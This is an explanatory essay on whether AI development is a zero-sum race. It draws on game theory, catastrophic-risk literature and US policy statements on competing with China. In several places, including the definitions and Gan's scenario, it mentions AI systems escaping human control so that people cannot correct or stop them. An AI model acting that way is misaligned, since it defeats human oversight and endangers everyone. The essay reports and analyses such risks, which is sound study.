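# Is technology a zero-sum contest? Joint and competitive governance of AI and other catastrophic risks

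## What does it mean to say that technology is not zero-sum?

Many politicians and company leaders describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between countries, above all the United States and China. In a race one side wins what the other loses, and people who see AI this way tend to favour competitive governance, meaning policy that aims first to stay ahead of the rival. Others group AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology as technologies that could leave every country far better off or ruin them all. They tend to favour joint governance, meaning rules, limits or institutions that rival states agree on and uphold together. Both camps borrow the term "zero-sum" from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The term has an exact meaning there, and by that meaning someone who says a technology is "not zero-sum"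 is claiming rather little.

### Fixed and variable totals

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each race to develop a technology or hold back, and only market share is at stake. A country that races alone takes 5 units of trade from the other. If both make the same choice, their market shares don't change. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

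| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, +5 |
| **A races** | +5, −5 | 0, 0 |

The two countries' payoffs in every cell sum to zero. Any other fixed total would make the same kind of game, as when two firms divide a market of 100 units, so game theorists also call these games "constant-sum." Here, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The two have nothing to negotiate about, because any change in outcome that helps one country hurts the other.

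Now suppose that if two countries both rush to develop the technology, their race ends in an accident and each loses 50.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, +5 |
| **A races** | +5, −5 | −50, −50 |

Three cells still sum to zero, but the fourth sums to −100. The total now depends on what the countries do, so the game is non-zero-sum. (The total can also be positive. If both countries hold back and share a discovery worth 20 to each, the top-left cell sums to 40.) The accident also makes holding back the better choice for A if it expects B to race, since A loses 5 by holding back and 50 by racing. But the countries' interests still conflict. Each would most like to race alone at the other's expense, and each has a motive to persuade the other that it will not give way.

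In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) studied this mixture of conflicting and common interests. He treated pure conflict as a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination and "otherwise not even in war". Two enemies who both want to keep a war limited share an interest, however much they hate each other. The committee that awarded him a share of the economics Nobel Prize (2005) singled out his point that almost all decisions involving several people combine both kinds of interest.

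Schelling imagined Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, unable to communicate, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win by choosing the same station, it is pure coordination. If both win by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty gains more at another, they are both partners and opponents. Schelling called this a "mixed-motive" game, and his examples include wars, strikes, blackmail and traffic jams.

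So a contest that is not zero-sum can still involve conflict. In Schelling's account, one side can gain by threatening, bargaining or offering restraint only when both sides have something to lose together. In a zero-sum game, a player can ignore whatever the opponent says and choose the strategy that limits its own worst loss. A shared interest in limits may even give one side a reason to refuse to discuss them. Schelling observed that if the United States became readier to use atomic weapons against a local attack because it believed the war would stay limited, the Soviet Union might refuse to talk about limits in order to keep the Americans afraid.

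The idea is less obvious than it looks. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist turned Labour minister who was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey told him that he had always thought conflict and common interest were separable, and had not realized that the same relationship could contain both.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Two mixed-motive games come up often in arguments about arms races and AI. One is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with an interest in nuclear strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* tells the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long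 sentence. If both confess, they each get a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, they each get a token one.

The numbers in the next table come from the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), with the choices relabelled for two countries.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

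If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B by the same reasoning, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 2. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is the only one in this game, since from any other cell at least one country gains by switching to racing. The totals in the cells are 4, 3, 3 and 2, so the game is not zero-sum, yet two rational players end up in the cell with the smallest total.

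The trust dilemma, better known as the stag hunt, comes from a passage in Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a deer, but any of them can leave to chase a passing hare. In Skyrms's version, a share of the deer is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, and a hunter who waits for the deer alone gets nothing.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
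| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two stable outcomes. If both countries hold back, one that switches to racing drops from 4 to 3. If both race, one that switches to holding back drops from 3 to 0. Both prefer the first outcome, but whether each should aim for it depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that B will hold back, A can expect 4*p* from holding back and gets 3 from racing whatever B does. A should therefore hold back only when *p* is above 75 per cent, and should race if, for example, it thinks B is equally likely to do either.

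Players defect for different reasons in the prisoner's dilemma and in Skyrms's stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, as the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a state has both offensive and defensive reasons to defect: it gains by exploiting a trusting partner, and it protects itself against an untrustworthy one. In the stag hunt, only the defensive reason remains. If one player moves first in full view of the other, the first player in a stag hunt can safely wait for the deer, because the second will see this and want to join in. In a prisoner's dilemma, the second player will take advantage of a first player who cooperates. Information about a rival's conduct can therefore resolve a trust dilemma like the stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma also needs some change in the payoffs.

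Repetition is one such change. Suppose two countries play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, with a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Skyrms considers two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other country defects and then defect in every later round. Two conditional cooperators earn 2 each per round, for an expected total of 5 each. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4.5, while the cooperator earns 1.5. Two constant defectors earn 2.5 each. Conditional cooperation is now the best reply to itself, as defection already was, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a stag hunt. Cooperating is still risky, because a country that meets a constant defector earns 1.5 by cooperating conditionally and 2.5 by always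 defecting.

Cooperation also becomes harder as the number of players grows. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If a hunter needs ten others, and each independently stays at his post 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten stay is about 60 per cent. With the payoffs above, that is too low to make waiting for the deer worthwhile.

### The security dilemma

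Jervis thought that relations between states involve a further difficulty that the stag hunt leaves out, the security dilemma. Many of the measures a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. People can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but few military precautions are so harmless. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw it as a threat. Jervis thought the British were partly right about the German fleet but overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

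The security dilemma is most severe for states that could not survive a single mistake about a rival's intentions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely wait for an aggressor to reveal itself because the sea protected it, but Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

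Applying the argument to AI requires four more terms. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a large part of humanity or to civilisation as a whole. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds capable people. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

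*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes what amounts to a security dilemma over superintelligence. Advocates of an American project say the United States should build superintelligence first to protect itself, because a rival that got there earlier could dominate everyone else. A rival that shares this belief will see the American project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, and so to its survival, and may consider attacking the data centres before the work is complete.

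### Three claims and the gaps between them

Someone who says that technology is not zero-sum may be making any of three claims. The *payoff claim* is that the gains and losses from a technology do not sum to a constant. The *stakes claim* is that transformative technologies move whole civilisations towards flourishing or decline. The *governance claim* is that states should therefore govern such technologies jointly.

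People often conflate the stakes claim with the payoff claim. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* page makes the stakes claim, saying that AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology could make life substantially better if managed properly and could bring humanity close to extinction if not. In *Our mission*, the institute, founded in 2014 to steer such technologies away from extreme risks, goes on to the need for coordinated action "even amongst rivals". Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, start from the payoff claim that one country's use of an AI model need not stop another from using it. They conclude that competition over AI resembles a stag hunt more than a race, and call for multilateral institutions to govern it. But the fact that many can use a resource at once shows at most that the total payoff can vary, which is also true in a prisoner's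 dilemma. To establish a stag hunt, they would have to show that each country prefers shared restraint to its own lead.

The payoff claim does not establish the stakes claim, as an example from 1903 shows. A British army memorandum from that year, which Jervis reprints, weighed building a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money" for nothing. The memorandum left out the case in which neither built. Both empires would then have kept their money and been no worse off relative to each other, so the total payoff was not constant. The contest was non-zero-sum, but no civilisation's survival depended on it. If Schelling was right that nearly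 every conflict is mixed-motive, the payoff claim holds for almost any technology that rivals compete over. The stakes claim needs a different kind of evidence, about how much a technology can do and to how many people.

That evidence would also have to cover both surviving and flourishing, which the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) distinguishes in *Better Futures*. Surviving means avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing concerns how good the future is if humanity survives, since a civilisation could avoid every catastrophe and still be far worse than it could have been.

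The governance claim also doesn't follow from the stakes claim, but for a different reason. During the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Advocates wanted to race precisely because they believed the weapon could bring catastrophe. Jervis quotes their answer: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

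The payoff tables show how both sides could reason consistently. Multiplying every number in the prisoner's dilemma by a thousand raises the stakes a thousandfold, but each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. The best choice depends on which outcome in the table is catastrophic. If catastrophe follows when both countries race, each has a strong reason to avoid a race. If it follows when one country holds back alone, as advocates of the hydrogen bomb feared, an equally large harm is a reason to go faster. Someone who fully accepts the claim about the stakes therefore still has to decide which of these dangers is greater.

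People disagree about superintelligence on the same point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and advocates of racing conclude that the United States must be that owner. Katzke and Futerman accept the premise for the sake of argument but reach the opposite conclusion. They reason that anything powerful enough to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and that racing makes losing control more likely. Because even the apparent winner may face ruin, they argue that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to, which makes the contest a trust dilemma. Their conclusion depends on how likely loss of control is and whether governments believe the risk is real. Formal models of AI races examine both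 questions in detail.

Others argue that the case for cooperation depends on how close the competitors are. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives 50 million dollars and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the starting line, may reasonably run. Two runners who start level would do better to call the race off. By this reasoning, the governance claim weakens as one rival pulls ahead, even though the stakes stay the same. The claim also requires that each runner can tell whether the other has stopped, and Goldstein and Salib accept that even after an agreement, each country would worry that the other was still racing in secret.

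## Do powerful technologies carry whole civilisations towards flourishing or decline?

The stakes claim has an optimistic half, that nearly everyone gains from a transformative technology, and a pessimistic half, that nobody escapes the harm. The evidence for each half is different, and a reader can accept one without the other.

### Shared gains

The journalist Robert Wright made a well-known case for the optimistic answer in *Nonzero* (2000). He argued that new technologies keep creating situations in which people can gain by working together, and that societies that take these chances tend to outcompete those that don't. For example, Shoshone families in the Great Basin of North America foraged on their own for much of the year. When rabbits were plentiful, families joined up under a "rabbit boss" to drive them into a net too large for one household to use. Writing, money and better transport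 had a similar effect over longer distances, because they let strangers trade and keep track of what they owed each other. In Wright's account, the group of people who depend on one another has grown from bands to chiefdoms to states and now includes most of the planet, and he expected government to expand with it.

Wright saw war, not goodwill, as one of the main causes of cooperation, because a group that worked together could defeat a group that did not. This complicates his evidence, because if victors absorb the people they defeat, societies will keep getting larger even where the defeated gained nothing by joining. Explaining cooperation by war also leaves open how it could extend to the whole world, which has no outside enemy. Wright thought that shared dangers such as environmental damage might take the enemy's place.

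Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that great abundance would weaken the motive to fight. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he considered what would happen if advanced AI vastly multiplied the resources available to everyone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two countries have 1 unit of resources each, and AI will turn their 2 units into 2,000. Each gets 1,000 if they share peacefully, but if they fight, the winner gets 2,000 and the loser still has 1.

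Whether a country should fight depends on how much it values the second thousand units compared with the first. Economists usually assume that people value extra resources less when they already have a lot. Under logarithmic utility, a common version of this assumption, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of well-being. A country with this utility should fight only if its chance of winning exceeds log 1,000 / log 2,000, or about 91 per cent. If AI only doubled the total to 4 units, a chance above 50 per cent would be enough. A country that valued every unit equally would also fight at roughly even odds, even over 2,000 units. Drexler's argument therefore works for countries that value extra resources less and less as they gain more.

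It works less well for things nobody can multiply, such as status or the power to set international rules. Abundance also does not remove the fear behind the security dilemma. A country content with its 1,000 units may still attack if it expects its rival to attack first.

### Shared ruin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could close physics departments or confiscate glass, but the secret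 would get out, and some of the people who learned it would destroy cities. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, or solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake. People also have widely varied motives, with many acting largely from self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if global output falls by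 more than half for over a decade. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| Vulnerability | How devastation happens | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (type 1) | Individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| "Safe first strike" (type 2a) | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it | Nuclear rivals that cannot protect their weapons from a surprise attack |
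| "Worse global warming" (type 2b) | A great many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours |
| "Surprising strangelets" (type 0) | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated users miss | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

An agreement between rival states applies most directly to "safe first strike" and "worse global warming", because in both cases people cause the disaster by doing what seems best for themselves. States would also have to watch their own populations closely to guard against "easy nukes". An agreement offers less protection against a danger that all its members have overlooked.

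A technology can also have hidden dangers, and rivalry can lead its developers to go ahead before they understand them. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to find out whether it would. Its leaders might have gone ahead anyway because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

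Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The historical record cannot settle the question, since by his count no civilisation has yet destroyed itself with its own inventions. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls the worst discoveries "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He expects that people will probably find some, and sooner with superintelligence's help. He admits to giving no detailed argument for this, and suspects that whether people believe it depends on their training, since physicists and chemists have a stronger sense than economists of how much power lies hidden in matter. He adds that a recipe's danger depends on what else exists when people find it. For example, a pathogen that would devastate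 one population might not harm an immune one.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the next century carries a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the risk at about one in ten from AI that does not share human values, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each from nuclear war and climate change. He put the risk from all natural causes together at about one in ten thousand. The natural figure has the firmest basis because researchers can check it against the geological record and the lifespans of other mammal species, while the others are Ord's judgements about events that have never happened.

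The Future of Life Institute bases its mission on the belief that how people develop and use powerful technology will be the most important factor in the future of life. This is a stronger claim than Ord's figures imply, because a technology can pose grave dangers without mattering more than political institutions or the distribution of power, which also determine what people do with it.

### How much danger is growth worth?

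In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses two simple models to work out how much risk of extinction a society should accept for the wealth AI might bring. In the first, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and society chooses only when to stop. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1*T*), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−0.01*T*).

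One more year of AI brings 10 per cent more consumption and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones uses the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which he calls *v*. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as 1 per cent times *v* is less than 10 per cent, so *v* must be below 10. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to consumption, so *v* rises.

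How fast *v* rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

With logarithmic utility, *v* equals 6 plus the logarithm of the growth in consumption. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, during which the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. When γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today, and it reaches 10 when *c* is only 1.57. Society should stop using the AI after 4.5 years, at a cumulative risk of 4 per cent. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2 per cent. If the danger is 2 per cent a year instead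 of 1, society should use the AI only while *v* is below 5. Because *v* is already 6, society should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases.

In Jones's second model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for each of three rewards.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% yearly growth and lifespans of 200 years instead of 100 |
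|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because well-being can't rise above its ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk, because the added years offset the danger of dying. Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if lives don't get longer, but can raise it above 90 per cent if they do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a similar result for consumption alone, in a model where the danger builds up as the economy grows. Once γ exceeds 1, society should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast the growth.

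Jones says that his yearly risk figures are "completely made up", and he leaves out spending on safety. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, which many would dispute. But his models show why people who face the same danger may disagree about whether to accept it. Extra consumption is worth more to the poor, so they have reason to accept larger gambles than the rich. A poor country and a rich one could agree on the chance of extinction and still want AI to develop at different speeds.

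### When faster progress is safer

Jones assumed that a society is safe if it leaves AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption because the world already contains technologies that could destroy it. They distinguish state risk, the danger of living with a given level of technology, from transition risk, the danger of moving to a new one. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk for as long as they exist, whereas the transition risk from the first atomic test ended once the test was over.

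If state risk is the only risk, developing technology faster helps. Total risk is the yearly danger at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, summed over all levels, and a faster society spends less time at each. Suppose a dangerous stretch of development carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. A society that takes 50 years to get through it has about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, while one that takes 25 years has about a 4.9 per cent chance. A society that stops halfway faces the same 0.2 per cent every year for ever, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If no safer technology lies ahead, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so moving faster cannot make it more likely that one ever happens.

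Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people who expect a safer future have mostly asserted it without much argument. They offer an economic reason to expect one. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they will sacrifice more for safety. In the model, new technology makes the world more dangerous unless a planner gives up some consumption to reduce the danger. The planner gives up nothing at first, and the yearly risk rises, but later gives up more and more, and the risk falls. They call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve". It leaves humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1, the same condition under which Jones's models imply caution.

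One simulation starts with a present risk of catastrophe of about 0.1 per cent a year. The risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Jumping ten years ahead in every technology at once raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Some of the parameters were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the figures are not forecasts.

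Faster development only brings transition risk forward if each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, but it raises the total risk if experiments become more dangerous when many happen at once. In the model, yearly transition risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. The time spent at each level of development is inversely proportional to speed, so the risk of passing through a level is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. With no change in policy, doubling the speed leaves the total risk unchanged if ζ is 1 and doubles it if ζ is 2. In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

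The argument about state risk does not show that a faster race to build AI would be safer. It assumes that all technologies speed up together, including protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival drops to zero. Their model also has a single planner with no rivals. In a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a society becomes.

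In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies the same distinction to AI. Gan explains that slowing down does not by itself make the move to a stronger model less dangerous, and it exposes people to existing models for longer. Delay reduces the total risk only if researchers use the time to make AI safer. In one scenario, 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. If a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then repeats the full-speed path, the chance falls to 8 per cent, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. The company finishes up to a year late, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. The scenario relies on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan points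 out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### Who gained from earlier technologies

The growth models treat humanity as if it had a single interest, but the history of technology gives little reason to assume this. Bostrom suggests that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who did not invent them. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, steam gunboats helped Britain attack along China's rivers and force open its ports. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost about 50 men.

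Industry spread just as unevenly. In *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980*, the economic historian Paul Bairoch (1982) estimated manufacturing output per person on a scale where Britain in 1900 equals 100. Between 1750 and 1900, Britain rose from 10 to 100, while China fell from 8 to 3 and India from 7 to 1. The eighteenth-century estimates are rough, but if they are approximately right, China and India manufactured less per person in 1900 than in 1750, rather than just growing more slowly than Britain. Jones notes that living standards in the United States are now about 50 times those of the least developed countries.

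A defender of the optimistic half can reply that the gains eventually spread. Life expectancy in India was below 30 in the early twentieth century and is now about 70, thanks partly to medicines and farming methods developed elsewhere. This is a good reason to think technology can benefit almost everyone over a century or two, though these later gains did not help the people who lived through the conquests.

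Gains did not spread automatically within the leading countries either. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology benefits most people only when institutions give workers enough power to claim a share. Early British textile mills made their owners rich while workers put in longer hours in crowded, unhealthy towns. The cotton gin made American cotton farming more productive and led planters to extend slavery across the South. Robert Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' Pause* that British output per worker grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12 per cent. Wages then began to catch up, which Acemoglu and Johnson credit largely to trade unions, wider voting rights and technologies that created new work. Other economic historians give more weight to investment and population growth.

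### A fork in the road, or a long road

Some critics doubt that AI will present civilisation with a choice between flourishing and ruin. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factory owners took a generation or more to profit fully from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations can change, which would give people time to notice failures and correct them. They favour policies that make society more resilient over policies that restrict AI to a few organisations.

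Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest on economic change and weaker on harms that don't require widespread use. Bostrom describes a disaster in which five semi-skilled people spend a year making a pathogen that could kill billions. Such a group would not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the best place to stop misuse is downstream, where attackers try to carry it out. For biology, this could mean checking orders for synthetic DNA. Neither side has settled the empirical question of whether such defences would stop a determined group. Gan's scenario also runs for a year and a half, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades. If they are right, the uneven spread of steam power and electricity is a better guide to AI than Bostrom's urn.

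MacAskill takes catastrophe seriously but objects that avoiding it would still leave most of the future's potential value unrealised. In his illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, humanity has a more than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but the future if it survives is less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. If the figures are exactly 80 and 10 per cent, guaranteeing survival would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making the future as good as possible in the cases where humanity survives would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent), which is 36 times as much.

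These numbers depend on how good the best feasible future would be, which nobody can observe, and MacAskill concedes that improving the distant future may be harder than preventing a catastrophe. But his distinction between surviving and flourishing doesn't depend on the numbers. Ord makes a related point when he counts a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Rivals could agree to prevent a disaster and still build a world in which most people have little freedom or wealth.

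### Which form of the claim survives

The claim that powerful technologies carry whole civilisations towards flourishing or decline is more convincing about decline, at least for some technologies. Benefits usually have an owner, who can sell, share or withhold them, though whether one state could keep the gains of AI for itself is a separate question. Some harms cannot be confined to one country. An engineered pathogen can spread back to the country that released it, and an AI system that nobody can control would threaten its builders along with everyone else. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens therefore has a reason to prevent such harms wherever they start.

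Estimates of how likely such harms are differ widely, from Ord's one in ten to the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent, and Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept either figure. AI also has uses that threaten only the people they are used against, such as guiding weapons or breaking into a rival's computers, just as the British at Omdurman had nothing to fear from their own machine guns. A government that sees AI mainly as a weapon of that kind will not see the danger itself as a reason to hold back.

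## Why do some governments and companies treat AI as a contest to be won?

The American government's main statement of AI policy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes AI as a race. It opens with a quotation from President Donald Trump, who wants the United States to achieve and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, quoted in Asia Times, the administration argues that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan then sets out more than 90 federal actions under three headings, which *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

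Some of these actions concern safety, such as research into controlling AI systems and tests of advanced models for national security risks. A government can therefore compete and still take dangers seriously, but none of this work depends on an agreement with China. *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promised that winning would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing" to the American people. This resembles the optimistic half of the stakes claim, except that the promised benefits go to one nation.

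The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had gone further in its annual report of November 2024. Its top recommendation, as quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies and to give their supplies the highest defence priority. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commissioners considered the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. Axios (2025) found broad support in both American parties for outcompeting China.

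The language grew blunter in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

### The case for staying ahead

Advocates of racing argue that a lead in AI brings power, that a rival would use that power badly, that the rival will not stop, and that a country with a lead has more room to be careful. A reader can accept some of these arguments without accepting the others.

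Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made the argument about power to Reuters, saying that countries which first exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) goes further and compares superintelligence to the technology behind the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far more advanced weapons defeated Iraq's large army in about 100 hours of ground fighting, with few losses of its own. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. A Chinese official could make the same argument, and the result would be the security dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

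Some people want a particular side to win because of its values. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. He believed that China's leaders want AI to control their population and intend to spread that model abroad, and he proposed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose." Aschenbrenner feared that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, because robotic soldiers and police would never refuse an order. Anyone who, like Ord, counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe would then see a rival's victory as a disaster that policy should prevent. Rendall and colleagues call Aschenbrenner's fear reasonable, but reply that an American monopoly could also bring a dictator to power at home. This argument for an American victory therefore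 depends on how well American institutions would restrain whoever controlled the technology.

Advocates also doubt that any agreement would hold. Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful, at least in the early period around superintelligence. When two countries have thousands of nuclear warheads each, a few hidden extra ones change little. But if a few months' head start on superintelligence could decide the contest, each side would have a strong motive to break out of the treaty and would fear that the other was about to. Even in a trust dilemma, a country will race if it believes its rival almost certainly won't hold back. People disagree about how likely restraint is. In The Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had called for a race on "threadbare evidence".

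The argument about caution is meant for people who worry about losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up part of that lead to work on safety. Suppose a country needs 9 months of extra research before it can trust its system. If it is 12 months ahead, it can do the research and still finish first, but if it is only 2 months ahead, it would finish 7 months behind.

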